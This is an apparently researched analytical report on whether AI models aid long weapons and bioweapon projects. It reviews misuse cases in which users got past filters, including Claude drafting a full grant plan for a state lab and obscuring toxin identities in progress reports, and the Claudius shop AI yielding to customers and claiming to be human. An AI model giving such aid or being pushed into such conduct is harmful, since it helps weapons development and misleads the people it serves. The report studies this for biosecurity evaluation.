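In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus that could cause a pandemic if it adapted to people. Claude helped with study design, data analysis, writing and choosing which experiments to do first. The research was at a very early stage. Anthropic's filters had confined the work to its weakest models, and the company describes the help as "primarily clerical".

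That word is odd for some of the work, since designing a study and choosing between experiments are jobs for a senior scientist. Anthropic based its rating on a detailed look at the messages, but also on its general view that these models cannot do expert-level biology. If they can't, their suggestions about design may have been worth little. That inference is reasonable, but a biologist's review of each suggestion would be better evidence, and Anthropic doesn't report one.

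In another case, a customer of a service that resold access to Claude used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. Claude wrote all of it, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and what to do if things went wrong. The filters allowed the request because the stated aim was to find out how to weaken a virus.

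The second user probably got more scientific help in an hour than the first did in weeks, so length of use is a poor guide to how much AI contributed. This is some evidence against the view that most of the weapons risk comes from sustained help. A grant application written in an hour, for a laboratory that says it already has the facilities, looks a lot like the quick plan that Anthropic provisionally left out of its analysis in 2025.

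But a grant application is a plan written to persuade a funder. Anthropic doesn't say how much the user already knew, whether anyone submitted the draft or whether a reviewer thought it was good. The experiments would also produce unexpected results, and the scientists would then have to revise the plan themselves or return to a model for help. If they returned every week, the case would become one of sustained support.

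The remaining three cases mostly involve writing and computing. In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The request led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with ties to military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and Claude went on to help edit the project's research papers. In the second case, a researcher built a catalogue of animal toxins and software to optimise them, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other medicines. In the third, a researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national programme and co-wrote its quarterly progress reports with Claude, which had instructions to stay vague about what the substances were.

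Anthropic's filters did little to slow the two toxin projects. The company says this was by design, because it built the filters to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the people on these projects were experts working on new compounds.

Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity by what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which it says were ordinary civilian science. McPhillips reported that all 35 involved potentially concerning activity, a reading that Anthropic's wording invites. Overall, Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that scientists connected with certain states do significant dual-use research and want American models badly enough to break the rules to get them. It does not conclude from them that a biological threat with help from Claude is imminent.

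### Plenty of staff work, little management

Of the six functions, the cases score highest on carrying out tasks and administration. The table covers the three best-described weapons cases and the biology cases together.

| Function | Yemeni cell | Drone team | Moscow buyer | Biology cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and splitting up work | People assigned the posts | Not described | Claude worked out purchasing steps for a manager | Strong in one case: a full research plan |
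| Keeping records between sessions | Not described | Code stayed in project files | Spreadsheets and office tools | Progress reports |
| Carrying out tasks | Strong | Strong | Strong | Mixed |
| Coordinating people or parallel workstreams | People ran several copies of Claude | Not described | Some, through shared tools | None described |
| Finding out why something failed and revising | Claude's help sought after the test; result unknown | Tests in simulation and on boards | None described | Some help with interpreting data |
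| Administration, purchasing and reporting | Not described | Not described | Strong | Grant applications and reports |

The weak rows matter most for whether AI could manage a weapons project. A person or an institution set the goal in every case, and most cases involved colleagues or superiors who could share the supervision. The Yemeni cell managed its copies of Claude, the Moscow buyer reported to a director, and the Chinese intelligence writer led a team. The grant application is the best example of AI planning in the eleven cases, but it covered only one project at one laboratory.

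There is almost no evidence of AI keeping records for weapons projects. Anthropic describes in detail the persistent memory files used by hackers and propagandists, but mentions none for the weapons developers. They may have used such files without Anthropic thinking them worth reporting. Another possible reason is that these users tried to keep Claude from knowing what the work was for. An AI can't sensibly order the stages of a missile programme if it believes it is writing software for something else. Hiding the purpose therefore limits how much of the management a weapons group can hand over to the AI, at least while it uses a commercial model that might refuse. A group running a model on its own computers would not face that limit, and the Chinese researcher in GTG-17002 was already running one alongside Claude.

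The cases also provide little evidence of how long AI can keep a project going. The drone team had at most 15 weeks, and the virus researcher had several weeks. The Chinese proposal went through many drafts, but Anthropic does not say over what period. It calls the Yemeni work a sustained effort, also without saying how long it lasted. Several of the hacking campaigns are better documented on this point than any of the weapons cases.

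### Does the help end where the hardware begins?

Most of the information work in the weapons projects closely resembled that in the digital campaigns. The Yemeni cell organised its copies of Claude like a software team, the Moscow buyer automated an office, and the person writing the anti-torpedo proposal had Claude criticise and revise its own drafts. The hackers and propagandists had already used every ability these tasks required.

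The recorded projects appear to stop short of a working weapon partly because Anthropic can see only some of the work. The rocket apparently failed, the drone software got as far as circuit boards, and the biology cases consist of plans, data and reports. But the records would look much the same if projects that use AI often succeeded, because Anthropic sees conversations, code and documents, and bans accounts once it understands what they are for. If it banned the accounts behind twenty projects at the design stage, it would record no finished weapons, even if ten of those projects would otherwise have produced one.

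The Yemeni case is slightly better evidence because the cell did launch a rocket. Anthropic doesn't state outright that the rocket flew with software Claude had worked on, though it seems likely. If it did, people with a rocket and a workshop put AI's work into a physical weapon, which a group without a rocket could not have done. That step was slow and uncertain for them, but it did not prevent AI from contributing to the weapon.

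The physical step seems to stop some groups and only delay others, depending on what they already have. The eleven cases include only groups of the second kind. That might be because novices don't attempt such projects or give up before an investigator notices them, or because Anthropic chose to publish the most striking cases, which would tend to involve capable people.

Evidence from outside Anthropic could settle more of this. Governments and United Nations panels study recovered weapons, and someone could compare the software in a captured Yemeni rocket with the code in Anthropic's records. Anthropic says it shared threat information with public and private partners, so a government may already be able to make that comparison. Alongside the cases, the company published new tests of simulated drone and targeting tasks, but those tests can't show what this cell achieved.

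### What outsiders made of the disclosures

Most of the public reaction concerned the biology cases, and experts disagreed sharply about what they showed. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, read Anthropic's report before its release. He told Volz that it showed "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. That goes well beyond what Anthropic claims. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said in the same article that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Weber may have known more than Anthropic published, but the only reason he gave was the general one that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons.

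Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thought the cases could not support any conclusion about a weapons programme. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that he would want to see the researchers' publications, their institutions' affiliations, their funding and other evidence that the country has such a programme. He did not consider a military institute enough, because the American military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. The virologist Kristian Andersen went further, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, arguing that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology, since researchers often study mutations that have already appeared in nature.

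In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virology, objects that such comments ignore the most suspicious fact: the researchers in all five cases hid their identities and got round the controls. Koblentz had considered this, and said it might point to a secret programme or might just mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers.

Koblentz has the stronger argument, at least on access. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, so every scientist there who uses it has to get round the block, whatever the research is for. If scientists working on weapons are as likely to do this as other scientists, it isn't evidence of weapons work, and a scientist we thought 1% likely to be working on a weapon is still 1% likely afterwards. The request to keep the toxins vague in progress reports is different, because a regional block doesn't explain it. The reason might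 have been a weapons secret, a commercial secret or a state programme's habit of secrecy, and Anthropic had no way to tell which.

Wain-Hobson also relays a BBC report of a much cruder case, in which somebody asked Google's Gemini model for a complete guide to producing weaponised biological agents. Anthropic considers such open malice a frequent sign of an unsophisticated actor, and Klein said that Anthropic's own cases were nothing like it. A single request for a guide is also not sustained support, so the Google case adds little to the question here.

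The outside scientists were mostly unimpressed by how much AI contributed. Wain-Hobson quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, formerly of the Institut Pasteur, who saw nothing in the cases that researchers could not have done without AI, but added that AI does bring such protocols within reach of more people. He may be right about wider access, but the eleven cases can't confirm it because the biologists in them were already professionals. enikos.gr's *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, judged the effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity risk relatively limited but expected that to change with models built specially for biology.

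Others doubted that anybody could check the claims. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an anonymous X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions. The complaint is fair, though an anonymous post carries little authority. Anthropic published technical traces for several of the hacking groups but nothing comparable for the weapons cases. It doesn't give the date or place of the rocket test, which might have let outsiders match the test with a launch they had observed. It also withholds the countries in the biology cases, which is reasonable because the scientists may be innocent, but this leaves readers to rely on the company's word.

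Anthropic also has a financial stake in how its claims are received. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Anthropic concludes from the biology cases that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is through programmes for vetted users, which it would presumably run and charge for. Weber recommended the same restriction, so the idea does not depend on Anthropic's interests. But neither he nor the company has shown that vetting would have caught a state-funded scientist with respectable credentials.

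John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies are in an uncomfortable position when they have to make such value judgements for a whole society without democratic oversight. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching and publishing the attempts, but he was more worried that the company did both voluntarily. Gounder adds that no American law required Anthropic to build the filter that blocked the first grant application. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar also objected to relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction by choice.

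## How well have tests measured AI support for long physical projects?

Controlled tests can include a group of people who did the same work without AI, which the field cases lack. Nobody seems to have run such a comparison on a physical project lasting many months. The closest is an eight-week laboratory trial. Other tests cover parts of the problem, such as writing software for simulated drones, finishing long software tasks and running a small shop. Most measure whether AI can do a task or explain it, and only the shop test comes close to measuring whether AI can keep a project on course.

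### Eight weeks at the bench

The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

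The researchers gave the participants a goal for each task but no instructions. Participants had to work out a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person. But with so few successes, the result is also compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

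Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated afterwards that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and some harm, but it makes a tripling of the success rate unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so the result deserves less weight than one from a planned analysis.

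Multiplying the estimate across the stages of a project would also be a mistake. Three independent tasks with a gain of 1.42 times each would give a gain of about 2.9 times for the sequence, but the model's estimate for completing the core sequence was 1.32 times. One possible reason is that the tasks were not independent, because the same people tended to do well or badly at several of them.

AI helped most with growing cells. About 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so roughly six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. It had more trouble assembling DNA, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the others but was no more likely to request the right ones.

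Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits the argument that some skills are easier to show than to describe. The cell-growing results count against that argument. More than half of the group without AI managed the task, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

### Who and what the trial left out

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, which would remove one obstacle participants faced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, especially for models connected to specialised tools or automated equipment.

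The trial also provides little evidence about experts, because it excluded them. Experts might gain more from the same models because they can ask better questions and reject bad answers, or less because they already know most of what a model could provide. Nearly everyone in the published weapons cases was a professional of some kind, so the best experiment and the best field evidence cover different kinds of people.

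The eight-week trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is about four weeks of full-time work. The organisers supplied the laboratory and its contents, and divided the process into separate tasks beforehand. Participants did not have to find a supplier, train a colleague or join the stages into one continuous project. The trial therefore mainly tested carrying out tasks, with some planning and some diagnosis of failures. It did not test whether AI helps with coordinating people or buying equipment.

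### Simulated drones

In September 2026, Anthropic tested a different part of weapons work by asking models to write flight software for a simulated drone (*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, 2026). The best model, Claude Opus 5, hit the target in 80% of launches in the easiest setting and in 20% across all nine settings. In the hardest settings, every model scored close to zero.

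The 20% is an average over settings that Anthropic chose, so a different mix of easy and hard settings would raise or lower it. It is useful for comparing models (the weakest scored 0.7%) but can't predict how a real drone would perform. Anthropic calls the reliance on simulation a clear limitation and accepts that nothing replaces hardware testing for equipment that has to work on a battlefield.

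The simulation also made learning easy. After each of up to 12 launches in a trial, the model received the result and could revise its software before the next one. A real team that crashed a drone would have to repair or replace it, and might have to guess what went wrong. The hacking campaigns had already shown that AI could revise its work when results came back quickly and clearly, so Anthropic's test measures the same ability on a new subject.

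### From a working week to half a year

The best-known measurements of how long a task AI can complete come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. By May 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

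METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

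Six months of work is 26 times as long as one week, or about 4.7 doublings (2^4.7 ≈ 26). At 3.6 months per doubling, that increase would take about 17 months. If the trend continued, models would therefore reach six-month software tasks in the spring of 2028.

Reaching it would still not mean that an AI could run a six-month physical project. A time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR says explicitly that it is not the length of time an AI can work by itself. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task, not a thousand-hour one. By that standard, much of what AI did in the longest criminal campaigns consisted of short tasks. Developing a weapon is more like METR's example of a long task, which is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

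Success half the time is also a low standard for a project in which every stage has to work. METR found that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a project had ten stages drawn at random from such tasks, the chance that it would include none the model always fails is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. Retrying would not help with the stages it always fails. A person could step in at those stages, but then the project would depend on having someone who could do what the AI couldn't.

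METR's original tasks are also tidier than real work, because they are self-contained and have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic test. It expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude, so a time horizon of a week in software might correspond to an hour or less in another field.

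Models did badly on the tasks in the November update that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article links these results to how developers train models. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but this is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear. For many decisions in a physical project, success is vague or slow to appear.

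Researchers disagree about how to interpret the growth. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but beyond half an hour difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look faster than it was, but it doesn't account for recent growth, because the leading models passed half an hour some time ago.

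Figures from inside an AI company are less impressive than METR's chart. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The agents therefore probably succeed half the time on tasks that take a person no more than a few hours, compared with about 40 hours in METR's chart. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated the human times and the two organisations chose different tasks.

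In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. He makes a good case that the forecasts are too high. But OpenAI's agents had completed only 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones in March, so they improved quickly on real work too.

OpenAI's results also varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model), but at only 35% of tasks that involved launching them. Watching a process and reporting problems is a large part of managing a project, so the 79% figure may be more relevant to physical projects. However, a training run produces continuous data about its condition, which a half-finished machine or a cell culture often doesn't.

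### A shop that lost money

Software tasks leave out customers, suppliers and money. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 operate a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, managed the business, and people did the physical work. *Project Vend* presents the experiment as a way to learn how AI might run things in the real economy.

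Claudius lost money over time. Anthropic later wrote that employees had goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that it had an "identity crisis" in which it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Claudius could surely have explained why a shop should not sell below cost, but it didn't stick to that rule when customers pushed it, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to have caused the losses.

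For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model and added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to set goals and approve strategy. The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable. Direct discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though the AI chief executive struggled to exert authority. Because the experimenters changed the model and the hierarchy together, it's hard to tell which change improved the results. The test also had no human shopkeeper working under the same conditions for comparison.

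The shop is still the best test here of planning, purchasing and administration over time. Its customers were harder on the AI than most colleagues would be, since some were trying to trick it. Members of a weapons group would have little reason to sabotage their own assistant, but they would argue with it, and a leader might insist on a bad decision, as Aum Shinrikyo's did. An AI manager that gives in to whoever pushes hardest would probably approve that decision.

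The table sets these tests side by side.

| Test | Length | Physical work | Group without AI | Management tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 156 hours over eight weeks | Yes, by novices | Yes | Little; each person worked alone |
| Anthropic's drone tests | Up to 12 simulated launches per trial | None | No | Revising after failure |
| METR's tasks | Up to about a working week of human effort | None | Human completion times or estimates | Planning within one task |
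| The office shop, first phase | About a month | Yes, by people around the AI | No | Pricing, buying and dealing with customers |

### What the developers' thresholds count

AI developers decide how strictly to protect a model partly by comparing it with thresholds, which are written descriptions of dangerous abilities. The chemical and biological thresholds cover long-term project management only indirectly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" level at a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar threshold for helping people with a basic technical background, and a higher one for helping moderately resourced state programmes.

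An AI that kept a weapons team's records, chased its suppliers and noticed when two results conflicted could cross any of these thresholds if it helped enough, but none of them lists such work as an ability to test for. OpenAI's "Critical" level comes closest because it includes a model that could use connected equipment to complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. An AI that directs people through the same process is likely to appear much earlier, and OpenAI's framework has no separate category for it.

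Anthropic came closer to accounting for sustained support in its 2025 protections, but it mostly pictured this support as a long series of questions and answers. Adding up the value of individual answers may miss some of what today's agents contribute.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes the danger mainly in terms of information and laboratory instructions. It also notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. Hong and colleagues cite the report when they write that AI's effect on people's performance in physical laboratories remains understudied. The usual biology benchmarks cover only short tasks, so a company can find that a model falls below a threshold without having tested how well it helps with long projects.

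Developers use misuse incidents to fill part of this gap. Anthropic's drone study uses simulations to show how fast models are improving. As evidence that the threat is real, Anthropic says its investigators have already found people "successfully using models for this kind of work". This division is sensible, but "successfully" overstates what the published cases show. The people in those cases got useful software from Claude, but the only physical weapon test that Anthropic describes appears to have failed.

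Anthropic's incidents involve real weapons developers, and its simulations allow a fair comparison between models, but both lack a comparison group of people attempting the same work without AI. The incidents are a better basis than the simulations for deciding what to block.

### Six months of cheese

A better test would use a harmless project that is hard to manage for the same reasons as a weapons project. Making a matured hard cheese, for example, takes months and practical skill, and a bad cheese could have many causes. Teams with engineering skills could instead build a small wind turbine that has to run for a month without repairs.

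The organisers would assign teams at random to use the ordinary internet, the internet and a chatbot, or an AI agent that keeps a persistent memory file and can draw up schedules, draft orders and ask for progress reports. Comparing the chatbot teams with the agent teams would show what sustained operational support adds to good answers, which no existing test can show.

People would do all the physical work, and the AI would have only the information they gave it and the instrument readings. The organisers would plan some setbacks, such as a supplier sending the wrong part or a thermometer starting to read two degrees too high. Halfway through, one member of each team would leave and a newcomer would continue from the notes. The organisers could also slip one false result into each team's records and measure how long a person or the AI took to detect it.

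The teams should include lone beginners, small groups with mixed training, and experienced professionals. The small groups are especially important because a group like Aum Shinrikyo might gain the most from an AI manager.

The number of teams a trial needs depends on how difficult the project is. If 6.6% of participants succeed without AI, as in the laboratory trial, and AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, researchers would need about 1,300 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (using a standard approximation and a one-sided 5% test). If 50% of teams succeed without AI and 70% succeed with it, the same ratio, they would need only about 70 teams in each group. A project that half the teams can finish without AI would therefore be far more informative than one that almost none can finish. Recording each intermediate step would also help, as it did for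 Hong and colleagues.

For each important decision, the organisers should record who proposed it and whether anyone overruled it. Otherwise they might credit the AI with managing a project when it only wrote up what people had already decided. The logs would also show whether teams accepted the AI's advice without reading it.

Even a good test of this kind would miss some of what makes weapons projects hard. Making cheese is legal, so the teams could ask friends for advice and buy supplies openly, and the AI would have no reason to refuse to help. A favourable result would show that AI can help manage a slow physical project under easy conditions, but a covert group would probably benefit less from the AI.

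A more practical problem is that the results would be out of date when published. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the trial ended. With a similar delay, the results of a six-month project would be for models that were a year old. If the length of software task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the newest models would by then complete tasks about ten times as long. The organisers could reduce the problem by switching teams to new models as they come out, as Hong and colleagues did, but they would then be measuring a mixture of models. They could also turn the parts that depend most on the model, such as finding the false record or handing over to a newcomer, into short tests and repeat them each time a developer releases a new model.
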